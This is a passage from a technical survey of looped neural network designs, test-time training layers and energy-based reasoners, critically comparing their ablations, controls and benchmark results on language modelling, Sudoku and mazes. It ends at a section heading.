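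Huang and colleagues then used the framework to design a new loop, OperLoop. It has four streams and replaces the inner product with the squared error ½‖o − t‖², which gives

Y ← (I − ηΛ)Y + ηHᵀ(t − o)

As in the delta rule, the correction shrinks as the value read from the state approaches the target, but here the target is the block's own output, so it changes on every pass. The network also computes a step size for each pass by multiplying the previous one by a number between 0 and 1, so the step size can only shrink, as in a typical learning-rate schedule.

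The table compares OperLoop with the other designs at two scales. The commonsense score is the average from the alignment experiment. The generation score averages six results on mathematics, code and reasoning tasks that require the model to write out an answer. The unlooped models have about 5 and 10 billion parameters, and the looped models have roughly half as many.

| Model | Commonsense, smaller (%) | Generation, smaller (%) | Commonsense, larger (%) | Generation, larger (%) |
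|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped Transformer | 62.19 | 23.89 | 66.40 | 36.42 |
| Parcae | 59.14 | 24.08 | 65.55 | 36.28 |
| Hyperloop | 58.93 | 22.67 | 65.77 | 36.57 |
| OperLoop | 59.77 | 25.58 | 65.90 | 37.46 |

Among the looped models, OperLoop has the best averages at both scales and the lowest perplexity. It also beats the unlooped Transformer on generation with about half the parameters. These results are useful for designing loops, but the margins are small. Two of the six generation scores come from variants of the same 164 programming problems, of which the smaller OperLoop solved 39 and Parcae 35. On the commonsense average, OperLoop leads the original Hyperloop by 0.84 points, but the aligned Hyperloop already gains 0.54 of those points.

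OperLoop's lead over Hyperloop is at least consistent. When Huang and colleagues trained both smaller models with six passes instead of three, OperLoop again scored higher on generation, 31.90% to 29.75%. Chance is unlikely to explain all three results. The extra passes improved both designs more than switching from Hyperloop to OperLoop did, but they raised the computation to 1.67 times that of the unlooped model.

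### The loss and the step-size schedule

To find out which parts of OperLoop matter, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time from the smaller three-pass model. In the "unconstrained" version, the network sets each step size between 0 and 1, regardless of the previous one.

| Loss | Step size | WikiText perplexity | Lambada perplexity | Commonsense (%) | Generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
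| Squared error | decreasing | 13.90 | 7.21 | 59.77 | 25.58 |
| Inner product | decreasing | 13.92 | 7.25 | 59.36 | 24.84 |
| Squared error | unconstrained | 13.93 | 7.15 | 59.80 | 24.02 |
| Squared error | fixed at 1 | 13.95 | 7.48 | 59.38 | 24.40 |

Replacing the squared error with the inner product makes every score slightly worse. The unconstrained step size does better than the decreasing one on Lambada perplexity and, very slightly, on commonsense accuracy, but it does worse on generation, where it scores below the fixed step and roughly level with Parcae's 24.08%. Huang and colleagues suggest that fluctuating steps cause oscillations that disrupt generation. They would need to measure those oscillations to support this, because with one seed per row the drop could also be noise.

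Each ablation also changes something besides the optimiser. Multiplying out the squared-error update gives

Y ← (I − ηΛ − ηHᵀH)Y + ηHᵀt

The term HᵀH mixes the four streams. Hyperloop lacks this mixing because it keeps a fraction of each stream separately, and the version of OperLoop with the inner-product loss lacks it too. The benefit of the squared error could therefore come from letting the streams exchange information. The step size also works as a gate, since a small η reduces the new write and preserves more of the old state. LSTMs have used gates to lengthen memory since the 1990s without reference to step sizes.

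### Controls that would separate the causes

A fair test would compare the aligned Hyperloop with an equally constrained design that breaks the transpose rule, such as one where each stream uses the next stream's read weight as its write weight. This version would have the same parameters, range of weights and total write as the aligned one. A second version could keep separate write weights but limit them to between 0 and 1. If the shifted weights worked as well as the aligned ones, tying the weights would be enough to explain the gain. If the separate, limited weights worked as well, their smaller scale would be enough to explain it. The transpose rule would gain support only if the aligned model beat both versions over several seeds.

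The shifted weights are all positive, so they would still give a preconditioned gradient step. A stricter control could turn read weights (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) into the perpendicular write weights (−r₂, r₁, −r₄, r₃). But the same read weights would then return what they returned before the write, without the block's new output, and the model might do badly for that reason alone. Likewise, the transpose rule may help simply because it puts new information where the next pass reads.

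The other designs could be tested the same way. OperLoop could use shifted weights in one factor of HᵀH, which would keep the mixing but break its link to the squared error. The momentum cell could be compared with an LSTM that receives the plain average of its last three inputs. If that LSTM matched the momentum cell on speech prediction, short-term smoothing would explain the gain.

The choice of what to hold equal can reverse a comparison's result. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) compares looped Transformers with versions that use different weights on different passes. At a fixed width, separate weights seemed mildly helpful. With the number of parameters fixed instead, the model with entirely separate weights handled longer inputs worst. On the group A₅, every model with three or more sets of weights failed to learn the task, while models that shared their weights learned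 it.

The closest existing test of a constraint that breaks the gradient form is in *Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026). The paper replaces Parcae's diagonal matrix A with one that rotates pairs of coordinates and shrinks all the pairs in a group by the same factor. No preconditioner can turn the frozen-target gradient into this update, because a preconditioner must be symmetric and the required matrix is not. The new matrix also has fewer trained parameters than the diagonal one.

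Zemtsov and colleagues trained both designs on sequences of 128 group elements, with ten seeds each, and measured how often each gave the correct final product. With 32 passes, the rotating version scored 89.4% on A₅ and 80.8% on S₅, compared with 69.2% and 53.1% for the diagonal version. Those scores are for the best number of groups, and the rotating version did worse than the diagonal one at some other settings. State tracking favours rotations, for the reasons given in the previous section, and the comparison does not include the aligned Parcae. Still, the rotation constraint violates the gradient form and produced a much larger gain on this task than alignment did on commonsense tests. An improvement after adding a constraint is therefore not in itself evidence that the loop performs gradient descent.

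## Experiments that change the inner objective of test-time training

If a hidden-state update works because it lowers an inner loss, interfering with that loss should make the network perform worse. TTT layers allow a direct test because their designers specify the inner loss, so researchers can minimise it further, reverse it or replace it.

Test-time training (TTT) layers are usually described as storing and retrieving information. Sun and colleagues observe that ordinary training compresses a huge dataset into a model's weights, and that users can later extract knowledge by querying the model. A TTT layer is meant to do the same with the text it is reading. Each gradient step writes a key-value pair into the weights W of a small network f, and the layer reads this memory by running f on a query. When Sun and colleagues measured the inner loss in a 125-million-parameter network, one step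 lowered it on the current token, and the updated weights' advantage over the starting weights grew as the text went on. This shows that the steps reduce the inner loss, but not that reducing it is what makes the layer useful.

In their paper on TTT and linear attention, Liu and colleagues drew three predictions from the storage account. A lower inner loss should improve task performance, reversing the gradient should harm it, and the layer should depend on its queries. They tested these predictions on a 760-million-parameter language model, a model that generates new views of a scene from two photographs, and an image classifier. The language and view models use a TTT design called LaCT, and the classifier uses one called ViTTT. All three use the dot-product loss −v·f(k), whereas the original TTT layers use a squared error.

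### Extra steps on the inner loss

Liu and colleagues increased the number of inner steps at inference in trained LaCT models, without changing the trained parameters. The inner loss fell, but the language model's predictions and the generated images got steadily worse.

This rules out the simplest version of the storage account, in which a lower inner loss is always better. But outer training had tuned the keys, values and step sizes for the original number of steps, and Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch between training and use. A defender of the storage account can give the same explanation. In MesaNet, which solves its regression almost exactly, cutting the number of solver rounds created the opposite mismatch and made predictions worse.

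A dot-product loss can fall while the memory becomes less accurate, because the loss keeps falling after the memory's output overshoots the target value. *Double-Take* (2026) points out that extra plain gradient steps on this loss only rescale what a linear memory writes, so interference between key-value pairs grows as fast as the stored values. LaCT limits this growth by normalising its weights after each update, but a larger write for the current tokens then leaves older tokens with a smaller share of the memory.

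Retraining with a different number of steps is a fairer test. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained models that take one inner step per batch of tokens and varied the batch size from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Larger batches, which mean fewer steps per text, clearly hurt a model based on LaCT. But each step used new tokens, so the result supports frequent updating and gives little evidence about whether fitting the same pairs more closely helps.

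### Gradient ascent on a dot product

For the gradient-ascent test, Liu and colleagues retrained every model from scratch with the sign of the inner step reversed, so that each step raised the inner loss. In another set of retrained models, they replaced the query with the key.

| Model | Measure | Original | Gradient ascent | Keys as queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, language | perplexity (lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 | 16.18 |
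| LaCT, new views | image quality in dB (higher is better) | 25.94 | 25.85 | 25.95 |
| ViTTT, images | accuracy (higher is better) | 79.34% | 79.61% | 79.18% |

Reversing the gradient barely changes the scores. Liu and colleagues report one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the small gains from ascent may be chance, but the reversal clearly did no serious harm.

The algebra explains why. A step of gradient ascent on −v·f(k) is

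W ← W − b∇(v·f(k))

For a linear memory, gradient ascent gives the update S ← S − b v kᵀ, which is the same as a descent step with the value −v. Negating v therefore restores linear attention. The values come from a trained matrix, and training can learn the negative of that matrix just as easily, so a network retrained with ascent can compute exactly what it would have computed with descent.

Some designs may pass the values through a nonlinearity that makes them hard to negate. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves that training can still compensate for a switch from gradient descent to ascent if the last layer of f is linear and has no bias. It can do so by negating that layer's starting weights and the matrix that reads the memory's output. The gradient for the last layer does not depend on that layer's own weights, while the gradient for the earlier layers changes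 sign with them. Ascent from the negated starting weights therefore mirrors descent from the original ones, and the outputs are identical. The result holds only if any extra operations on the gradient, such as normalising it, preserve this symmetry.

The ascent result does not count against storage, because the layer may still be storing pairs with the opposite sign on every value. The result does show that the sign a designer gives a dot-product loss is arbitrary once the outer loss trains the values. The ViTTT score is even weaker evidence against storage, because Hu found that the ascent option in ViTTT's code reverses only one of the memory's two parts. The other part, a small convolution, still uses gradient descent.

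### Gradient ascent on a squared error

The same switch from gradient descent to ascent fails for the delta rule. For a key k of length 1, a descent step multiplies the error v − Sk by 1 − b. An ascent step subtracts b(v − Sk)kᵀ from S instead of adding it, which multiplies the error by 1 + b, so the error grows with every write.

Negating the value does not repair this. With u = −v, the ascent update becomes

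S ← S(I + b k kᵀ) + b u kᵀ

The writing term is back to normal, but the term that used to erase part of the old answer now amplifies it. Changing the sign of the key or the value does not affect this term, because it contains the key twice and does not contain the value. Only a negative b would make it erase again, and designers keep b positive. The table shows what the memory returns when it repeatedly receives the same key with the value 2, with b = 0.5 and S starting at zero.

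| Number of writes | Squared error, descent | Dot product, either direction | Squared error, ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 113 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 20 | 6,649 |

(In the ascent columns the network has learned to negate the value.) A forgetting gate could stop the growth, but with b = 0.5 it would have to shrink the whole memory by a third at every token.

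Hu trained a small network using either gradient descent or gradient ascent on a plain squared error. In each episode the network saw 12 labelled examples from eight classes and had to classify one more. Over three seeds, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, with a standard deviation of about half a point for each. Ascent clearly lowered accuracy, though the network still scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Each class comes up only once or twice in an episode, so the error has little time to grow, whereas it would have far more in a long text.

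Hu also reversed the gradient, without retraining, in language models that use TTT-Linear, the original TTT layer with a linear memory. Perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,596 at 760 million parameters and from 11.34 to 1,530 at 1.3 billion. These results can't be compared with the LaCT result because the rest of the network had no chance to adapt, and a frozen dot-product model might fail just as badly.

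TTT-Linear is also an awkward case, since its squared error is not quite the delta rule's. The layer normalises the memory's output to a vector y before comparing it with the target v. Multiplying out the loss gives

½‖y − v‖² = ½‖y‖² + ½‖v‖² − y·v

At the start of training, normalisation keeps the length of y almost constant. The only term in the loss that then depends on the memory is −y·v, so the loss is in effect a dot product, and the network could compensate for a change of sign by learning values with the opposite sign. During training, the network learns a separate scale for each coordinate of y, so the length of y starts to vary and the gradient gains a correction based on the memory's own prediction. In three trained models, Hu found that this correction averaged 25% to 32% of the size of the whole gradient.

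Removing the correction from the 760-million-parameter model raised its perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace* from 12.77 to 13.15. Stopping the inner updates altogether raised it to 54.18. At least on this novel, the model evidently relies on its updates but only slightly on the correction. The remaining gradient still depends on the memory through the normalisation, so it may also correct some errors. Neither Hu nor Liu and colleagues trained a large TTT-Linear model with ascent, and its performance is hard to predict.

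Gradient ascent is therefore also harmless in other layers with a dot-product loss and trained values. In-Place TTT is probably one such layer. *Select-TTT* (2026) reports that it applies this loss to the last matrix of a Transformer's existing per-token layers. The argument does not apply to DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet or any other layer that subtracts its own prediction before writing. It also does not apply to MesaNet, which moves directly to the minimum of a squared error, because a squared error has no maximum.

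### Keys in place of queries

The experiment that uses the key as the query seems to be stronger evidence against the storage account. The layer has just written a value under that key, so reading with the same key should mostly return the value it already has. The memory would add new information only if an earlier token had a similar key.

Yet the models did about as well without separate queries, and Tandon and colleagues had already found the same. In a 760-million-parameter model based on LaCT, they replaced the query with the key and also read the memory before the update instead of after it. The loss rose from 2.818 to 2.819, which they treat as noise.

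Their model also had attention over the last 8,000 tokens, and the training texts were 8,000 tokens long, so attention could retrieve anything in the text without the TTT layers. LaCT's language model likewise combines its memory with attention over a window. The experiments show that a network can do without queries in its TTT layers if it has another way to retrieve. Testing whether the memory itself can retrieve would require repeating the substitution on a task where the answer lies outside the attention window.

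Liu and colleagues also report that in a trained view-synthesis model, queries and keys form separate clusters. They infer that the layer runs f on inputs unlike those it learned from, which would make retrieval unreliable. For a linear memory with additive writes, this doesn't follow. If every key's first coordinate were ten times larger and every query's ten times smaller, the two sets would look quite different, but all inner products, and hence all outputs, would be the same. LaCT's memory is nonlinear, so this argument doesn't apply exactly to it. Still, Liu and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary attention, so it is unclear whether the separation is unusual.

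### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues propose that TTT layers are really a learned form of linear attention. Their main theorem concerns any memory of the form f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for all the layers before the last, and the last layer is linear without a bias. For any loss L, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product of ∂L/∂f and φ(k). Writing g for −b ∂L/∂f, one step gives

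W ← W + g φ(k)ᵀ

This has the same form as linear attention's S ← S + v kᵀ, with φ(k) as the key and g as the value. The layer computes its output by multiplying the new W by φ(q), which acts as the query. Over a whole text, W is its starting value plus one g φ(k)ᵀ term per token, and momentum only rescales each token's g.

The condition on the bias is mild, because adding a constant entry of 1 to φ(x) turns a bias into one more column of W. Linearity matters more, since Liu and colleagues need a separate derivation with extra gates for the part of ViTTT that multiplies two projections entry by entry. Their derivation for LaCT has a gap, because it applies the Newton–Schulz iteration to each token's term separately, while LaCT uses the iteration to orthogonalise the accumulated gradient. The iteration is nonlinear, so the results differ once momentum has mixed several tokens.

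A larger reservation is that the theorem defines linear attention broadly. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key, value and query depend only on the layer's input at that token. In the theorem, φ changes as the earlier layers of the memory learn, and g may depend on everything the memory holds. For the delta rule, g is b(v − Sk), so DeltaNet also counts as linear attention, even though it can overwrite a stored value and, with b up to 2, solve parity, neither of which ordinary linear attention can do. Like the frozen-target construction, the theorem's rewriting is correct but fits layers that behave very differently.

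The ablations are more informative. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the layers one after another until only ordinary linear attention was left. Each row below includes all the changes above it, and a dash means the change did not apply.

| Change | LaCT perplexity | LaCT image quality (dB) | ViTTT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
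| Stop normalising the weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| Shrink the memory to one linear layer | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39 |
| Remove the learned step size | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | – | – |
| Remove orthogonalisation (in ViTTT, gradient normalisation) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

Liu and colleagues report that the full reduction makes results worse by 0.87 points of perplexity and 0.24 dB, and they describe this gap as the full TTT model's advantage. The figures compare the last row with the best row, in which only the last layer learns. Compared with the original LaCT, the full reduction is worse by 0.37 points and 0.21 dB, and it slightly improves ViTTT.

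Freezing the earlier layers of the memory improved all three models, which is evidence against the idea that a deeper memory stores more. *Modular TTT* (2026) also found no benefit from depth, and suggests this is because outer training has to find both a good function and a way of splitting it between layers that lets the memory learn well. The split affects how much a gradient step changes the function. For example, a memory that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6, but a small gradient step on both numbers changes their product in proportion to 2² + 3² = 13 in the first memory and 1² + 6² = 37 in the second.

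Removing orthogonalisation alone worsened the language model's result by 0.83 points. With orthogonalisation, a single linear layer with no momentum and no learned step size still beat the original LaCT. The loss from removing it is hard to reconcile with the claim that storage is irrelevant, because orthogonalisation reduces interference between the pairs stored in a linear memory. Suppose two keys of length 1 have an inner product of 0.6 and their values are perpendicular vectors of length 1. After a plain write of both pairs, either key retrieves the right value plus 0.6 of the other. After an orthogonalised write, computed with the formula in *Double-Take*, it retrieves about 0.95 of the right value and 0.32 of the other, so interference falls from 60% of the signal to 33%. Orthogonalisation also changes the size of each write, so reduced interference may not be the whole reason for the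 gain. The view-synthesis model did no worse without orthogonalisation.

The reduction to linear attention hurt performance much more in the original TTT layers. With a linear memory, these layers would be linear attention if they computed every gradient at a starting state of zero. Sun and colleagues instead compute gradients at weights that the layer updates every 16 tokens, so later gradients depend on what the memory already holds. In 125-million-parameter models, this change cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other part of the design.

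### Training the inner loop on the final loss

Yu Sun, the first author of the original TTT paper, reviewed an early version of the paper by Liu and colleagues. Sun had also co-written, with Tandon and Dalal, the work that dropped the key-value loss two months earlier. Tandon and colleagues blame that loss for a widespread belief that TTT on long texts is about memorising, and argue that TTT need not store associations between keys and values.

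Their replacement, end-to-end TTT, is a Transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it predicts each next token. After every 1,000 tokens it takes a gradient step on its prediction error, changing some of the ordinary per-token layers in the last quarter of the network. With ℓₜ(W) as the error on token t, and leaving the batches aside, the inner step is

W ← W − b∇ℓₜ(W)

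The outer loss is the average of the same errors, each measured just before the model learns from that token. Outer training differentiates through the inner steps to find starting weights from which the model learns well. An older technique, dynamic evaluation, also trains a model on the text it is reading, but starts from weights that were not trained for this. In a small network without attention, dynamic evaluation was only slightly better than having no memory, while end-to-end training came close to full attention.

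With this design, lowering the inner loss and lowering the outer loss become the same goal. But each step reduces the error on tokens the model has already read, which helps with later text only if that text resembles them.

End-to-end TTT uses the actual next token as its target, so it has no learned value that could compensate for a reversed gradient. Suppose a fixed matrix P turns the memory's output Wh into scores for the possible next tokens, where h is the memory's input, and let r be the observed token's indicator vector minus the predicted probabilities. A descent step of size b changes the scores for the same h by b(h·h)PPᵀr. Because P appears twice, negating it leaves this change the same, and an ascent step would make the observed token less likely in the same context. The ascent result for LaCT therefore gives no reason to expect that end-to-end TTT would also work with gradient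 ascent.

Tandon and colleagues compared the two inner losses in 760-million-parameter models on texts of 8,000 tokens. Attention alone had a loss of 2.827, and adding key-value TTT reduced it to 2.818. Switching the simplified key-value model to next-token prediction reduced the loss from 2.819 to 2.806, a bigger gain than key-value TTT had brought. The switch also removed the trained key and value matrices and let inner gradients pass through more of the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inner loss. The architecture itself made little difference, since the end-to-end model had a loss of 2.825 with no inner updates.

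At 3 billion parameters, end-to-end TTT kept a lower loss than full attention on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 fell behind as texts got longer. Some of that lead was already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had taken any inner steps, so inner steps cannot explain all of it. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the opening of a text, since later updates will adapt them to the rest. Training on texts of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

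They also tested whether the 3-billion-parameter models could find a pass-key hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens. Full attention found it 99% of the time, attention over the last 8,000 tokens without TTT 7%, end-to-end TTT 6%, and key-value TTT 1%. An 8,000-token window covers about 6% of such a text, so the window alone accounts for nearly all the successes of the models that had one. End-to-end TTT compresses a text and drops details that look irrelevant, so its low score is expected. But key-value TTT has an inner loss designed for recall, and it recalled nothing measurable beyond its attention window. This is more direct evidence against the storage account than the gradient-ascent result, at least for this model.

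## Experiments that force the update to descend a learned energy

A loop, unlike a TTT layer, can use the same objective on every pass. Energy-based designs train a network to output one number, the energy, for an input and a candidate state, and update the state by gradient descent on the energy. The gradient reading is then true by design, and experiments can test whether a loop restricted to these updates solves problems better than one that can learn any update.

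### Descent on answers

The first designs of this kind applied gradient descent to the answer itself. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced IREM, which starts from a random answer y to a problem x and moves it down the gradient of a learned energy E(x, y). Training runs a few steps and penalises the gap between the final y and the correct answer. At test time, the researchers tuned the step size so that the energy fell smoothly, and stopped when the energy no longer changed. On adding vectors with larger entries than those in training, IREM had a mean squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.1577 for the best of the other designs. IREM performed poorly when answers were discrete.

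*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduces IRED, which descends ten energies in turn, from smooth to sharp. Training corrupts a correct answer with noise and fits the gradient of each energy to that noise, which avoids differentiating through the whole descent. IRED also rejects any step that fails to lower the energy. On Sudoku boards with fewer given digits than those in training, it solved 62.1%, compared with 24.6% for IREM and 28.6% for a recurrent network without an energy. On boards like those in training, the recurrent network solved 99.8% and IRED solved 99.4%. In some of its failures, IRED gave a wrong board a lower energy than the correct one, so improving the descent could not fix those failures.

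Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, applied the method to language models of up to 800 million parameters, where the state that descends the energy is a prediction of the next token. They found that they had to randomize the step size during training. On a bracket-matching test, extra steps improved perplexity by 7.2% with random step sizes and worsened it by 1.5% without them.

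### Descent on hidden states

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) moved the descent from answers to hidden states. For Sudoku, the hidden state z holds 256 numbers for each of the 81 cells. The network adds z to a representation of the puzzle x and passes the sum through two Transformer blocks. It then reduces the output for each cell to one number and sums these numbers to get the energy E(z; x). A separate linear map reads the current answer from z.

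The state starts as random noise, and each update has three parts:

1. Rescale each cell's vector to a standard length and add Gaussian noise.
2. Compute the gradient of E at the noisy state and subtract α times that gradient, where α is the step size.
3. Rescale each cell's vector to the standard length again, which puts it back on a sphere.

E stays the same function on every pass, unlike a frozen-target loss, but it doesn't have to fall at every step. If the state is already at a minimum, noise can only raise the energy, and a long step can overshoot.

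Rescaling the state back onto the sphere can also raise the energy. Suppose the state is (0.6, 0.8), on a circle of radius 1, and E is half the squared distance from (0.2, 0). A gradient step with step size 1.5 moves the state to (0, −0.4) and lowers E from 0.4 to 0.1. Rescaling to length 1 then gives (0, −1), where E is 0.52, higher than the original 0.4. IRED would reject a step that raised the energy, but an Energy-Based Reasoner has no such check.

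### Training through the descent

Training divides each run into segments, at most four for Sudoku. Most segments have 15 to 21 steps, and the step size varies at random between segments. At the end of a segment, the loss compares the answers read from the last seven states with the solution. The outer gradient passes back through only those seven steps. The next segment starts from the final state, which is treated as a constant.

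Each update contains a gradient of E, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives. The Sudoku state has 20,736 entries, so the full matrix of second derivatives with respect to the state would have about 430 million. Gladstone and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to compute only the product of this matrix with a vector. The computation this takes grows linearly with model size. The Sudoku model trains in about three hours on one Nvidia H200 processor.

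A second term, the convergence loss, ties settling to correctness. It measures r, the average change in the state over the last two updates relative to the state's length, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(δ − r)/κ))

For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05, so a state that changes by 15% per step scores 0.88 and one that changes by 35% scores 0.12. The loss is lower when states with correct answers score high and states with wrong answers score low. Training therefore favors updates that keep changing the state while its answer is wrong.

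Small downhill steps alone could not keep a state moving fast indefinitely, because the energy has a minimum on the sphere and each large step lowers the energy toward it. If a state with a wrong answer keeps moving throughout a very long run, noise or overshooting must be contributing. Convergence is also defined loosely. On mazes δ is 0.75, so a state can count as converged while each update changes it by more than half its length.

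Both losses depend on E only through its gradient, so adding any function of the puzzle alone to E would not change them. Energy differences between two states of the same puzzle can still carry information, but neither loss directly requires a correct answer to have lower energy than an incorrect one.

### Sudoku and mazes

Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, each with 1,000 variants that preserve the rules, and tested on 422,786 other puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if all 81 cells are correct. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, and the model must mark the shortest path. The table gives accuracy from a single attempt. Most of the comparison scores come from the original papers. InfiLoop is the looped model from *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026).

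| Model | Learned energy | Parameters (millions) | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | Maze-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | no | 5–7 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | no | 5–7 | 93.0 | – |
| Fixed-Point Reasoners | no | 7 | 94.2 | 87.0 |
| Looped Flows | no | 5–7 | 97.9 | 86.7 |
| InfiLoop | no | 7 | 97.9 | 87.4 |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | yes | 1.8 | 99.4 | 87.4 |

The Energy-Based Reasoner has the best Sudoku score with the fewest parameters, but several loops without an energy come close. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) also keeps the state on a sphere but has no energy, and it reached 96.6% on Sudoku after training on five times as many distinct puzzles. It scored 87.9% on mazes, above the Energy-Based Reasoner, but the maze scores from 86.7% to 87.9% are too close to rank because the Energy-Based Reasoner's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across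 three training runs.

Maze-Hard also marks some correct answers as wrong because its labels contain only one shortest path per maze, even when several exist. When Chen and colleagues accepted any shortest path, the same model's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 94.1%.

The maze energy was learned from data, but Chen and colleagues still had to constrain it by hand to favor short paths. At first, the network learned negative contributions for cells on the path, so a long detour could have a lower energy than the shortest route. They fixed this by forcing every cell's contribution to be positive.

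On Sudoku, the model's accuracy kept rising when it ran for many more segments than the four used in training. It reached 92.0% after 8 segments, 96.8% after 16 and 99.4% after 64, or 1,344 descent steps. This benefit isn't specific to descent, because the Tiny Recursive Model also improved with more iterations, from 83.6% after 16 to 92.1% after 320. The comparison at 16 iterations favours the energy model more clearly, since it was 13 points ahead and used about half as much computation per iteration.

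### The ablations

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and retrained the Sudoku model after each change to see which parts matter. Each score comes from a single training run.

| Version | Accuracy from one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Full design | 98.96 |
| Fixed step size in training | 97.59 |
| Learned halting score in place of the convergence loss | 92.42 |
| Directly learned update in place of descent | 60.05 |
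| No convergence loss | 45.32 |

In the fourth row, the model has no energy, and the output of the Transformer blocks becomes the new state. The noise, normalisation and convergence-based halting remain. The 39-point drop is strong evidence that descent helps within this design, but it does not show that Sudoku requires descent, since the loops without an energy in the earlier table score between 87% and 98%.

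The learned update may also do badly because it inherits a design built around descent. Loops without an energy do better in designs made for them. The Tiny Recursive Model normally uses no attention on Sudoku, but a version that uses attention, as the ablated model does, reached 74.7%. That version has about four times as many parameters, so size may explain some of the difference.

Each descent step also applies roughly twice as many layers as a learned update. A learned update only runs the network forwards, while a descent step runs it forwards to compute the energy and then backwards to differentiate it. The backward pass produces a gradient because it uses the transposes of the forward weights. A stricter control would give the backward pass its own trained weights. This would keep the added depth and break the gradient form, though it would also add parameters.

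Removing the convergence loss lowered accuracy more than removing the energy did. Descent without the convergence loss scored 45.32%, compared with 60.05% for the learned update. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting when the model has no other halting mechanism. Adding a learned halting score, as in the Tiny Recursive Model, brought accuracy back to 92.42%, so most of the drop came from the lack of a training signal for when to stop. Chen and colleagues do not report a learned update with a learned halting score, so it is unclear how much the benefit of descent depends on the convergence loss.

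### Energy and gradient size as signals

Chen and colleagues use the energy to choose between several attempts at the same puzzle. They run the model from different random states and keep the answer with the lowest final energy. Choosing among five attempts raised Sudoku accuracy from 92.0% to 99.2% after 8 segments, and from 99.4% to 99.9% after 64. Choosing by energy worked better than choosing the attempt with the smallest gradient or the smallest last movement, and it nearly always picked a correct attempt when one existed.

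These comparisons leave out the simpler rule of picking the answer whose cell predictions are most confident. Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-Guided Recursive Model*, compared that rule with picking the lowest-energy answer, using a different recurrent Sudoku model whose architecture has its own energy. Each rule solved 1,574 of 2,048 puzzles, so choosing by energy does not always beat choosing by confidence.

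The size of the gradient along the sphere can be used to decide when to stop the model. On Sudoku, runs that end in a correct answer have small gradients and low energies, while wrong runs tend to keep larger gradients. Stopping when the gradient fell below 0.2 cut the average run from 64 segments to 5.6 without lowering accuracy. A threshold of 5 stopped runs too early and reduced accuracy to 74%. The size of the last movement also works as a stopping signal and does not require an energy. Fixed-Point Reasoners use it in a loop without one.

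Chen and colleagues report that their Energy-Based Reasoner matches the accuracy of Equilibrium Reasoners with 345 times less computation at inference. Most of this factor comes from how the two models were run. Equilibrium Reasoners made 128 attempts of 64 iterations each, while the Energy-Based Reasoner made eight attempts with early stopping. Fewer attempts account for a factor of 16, early stopping for about 11, and less computation per iteration for only about 2. Needing fewer attempts is a real advantage, but early stopping could also reduce the computation Equilibrium Reasoners use.

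The energy can fall while the answers get worse. Johansson (2026), in *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, trained a small model to satisfy logical formulas. The energy fell steadily during the descent, but the model satisfied about 56% of the clauses, compared with 95% without the descent. Each clause had three conditions, any one of which was enough to satisfy it, so random guessing would satisfy 87.5%. Johansson had trained the energy separately from the readout, the part of the network that produces answers, and the descent led to states that the readout had not been trained on. Energy-Based Reasoners avoid this problem by training the readout on states that the descent produces.

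### Puzzles with several solutions

Chen and colleagues also tested a 7-million-parameter version on puzzles with more than one valid answer. In N-Queens, the model receives a partly filled board and must place the remaining queens so that none attacks another. In graph colouring, it must colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Coverage is the share of distinct valid solutions the model finds in 20 attempts.

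On 10×10 boards, the Energy-Based Reasoner's first answer was valid 99.5% of the time, and its coverage was 92.0%. GRAM, a recurrent reasoner that samples different paths without a learned energy, gave a valid first answer 89.7% of the time and had 57.5% coverage. In graph colouring, the Energy-Based Reasoner made no errors, and its coverage was about three percentage points higher than GRAM's.

Two changes in training explain much of this success. The model follows two trajectories per puzzle and learns only from the one that ends nearer to a solution. Training also compares that trajectory with the closest valid solution instead of a fixed one. The model solved all 8×8 boards on the first attempt with both changes but only 65.4% without them, about the same as an ordinary looped Transformer (68.1%) and the Tiny Recursive Model (66.8%).

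Even without the changes, the Energy-Based Reasoner's coverage on 8×8 boards was 75.9%, against less than 27% for those two loops. The loops follow the same path every time, whereas it starts from random states and adds noise. Randomness alone, rather than the energy, could explain the gap, since GRAM reached 89.7% on the same boards.

### Energies built from the rules
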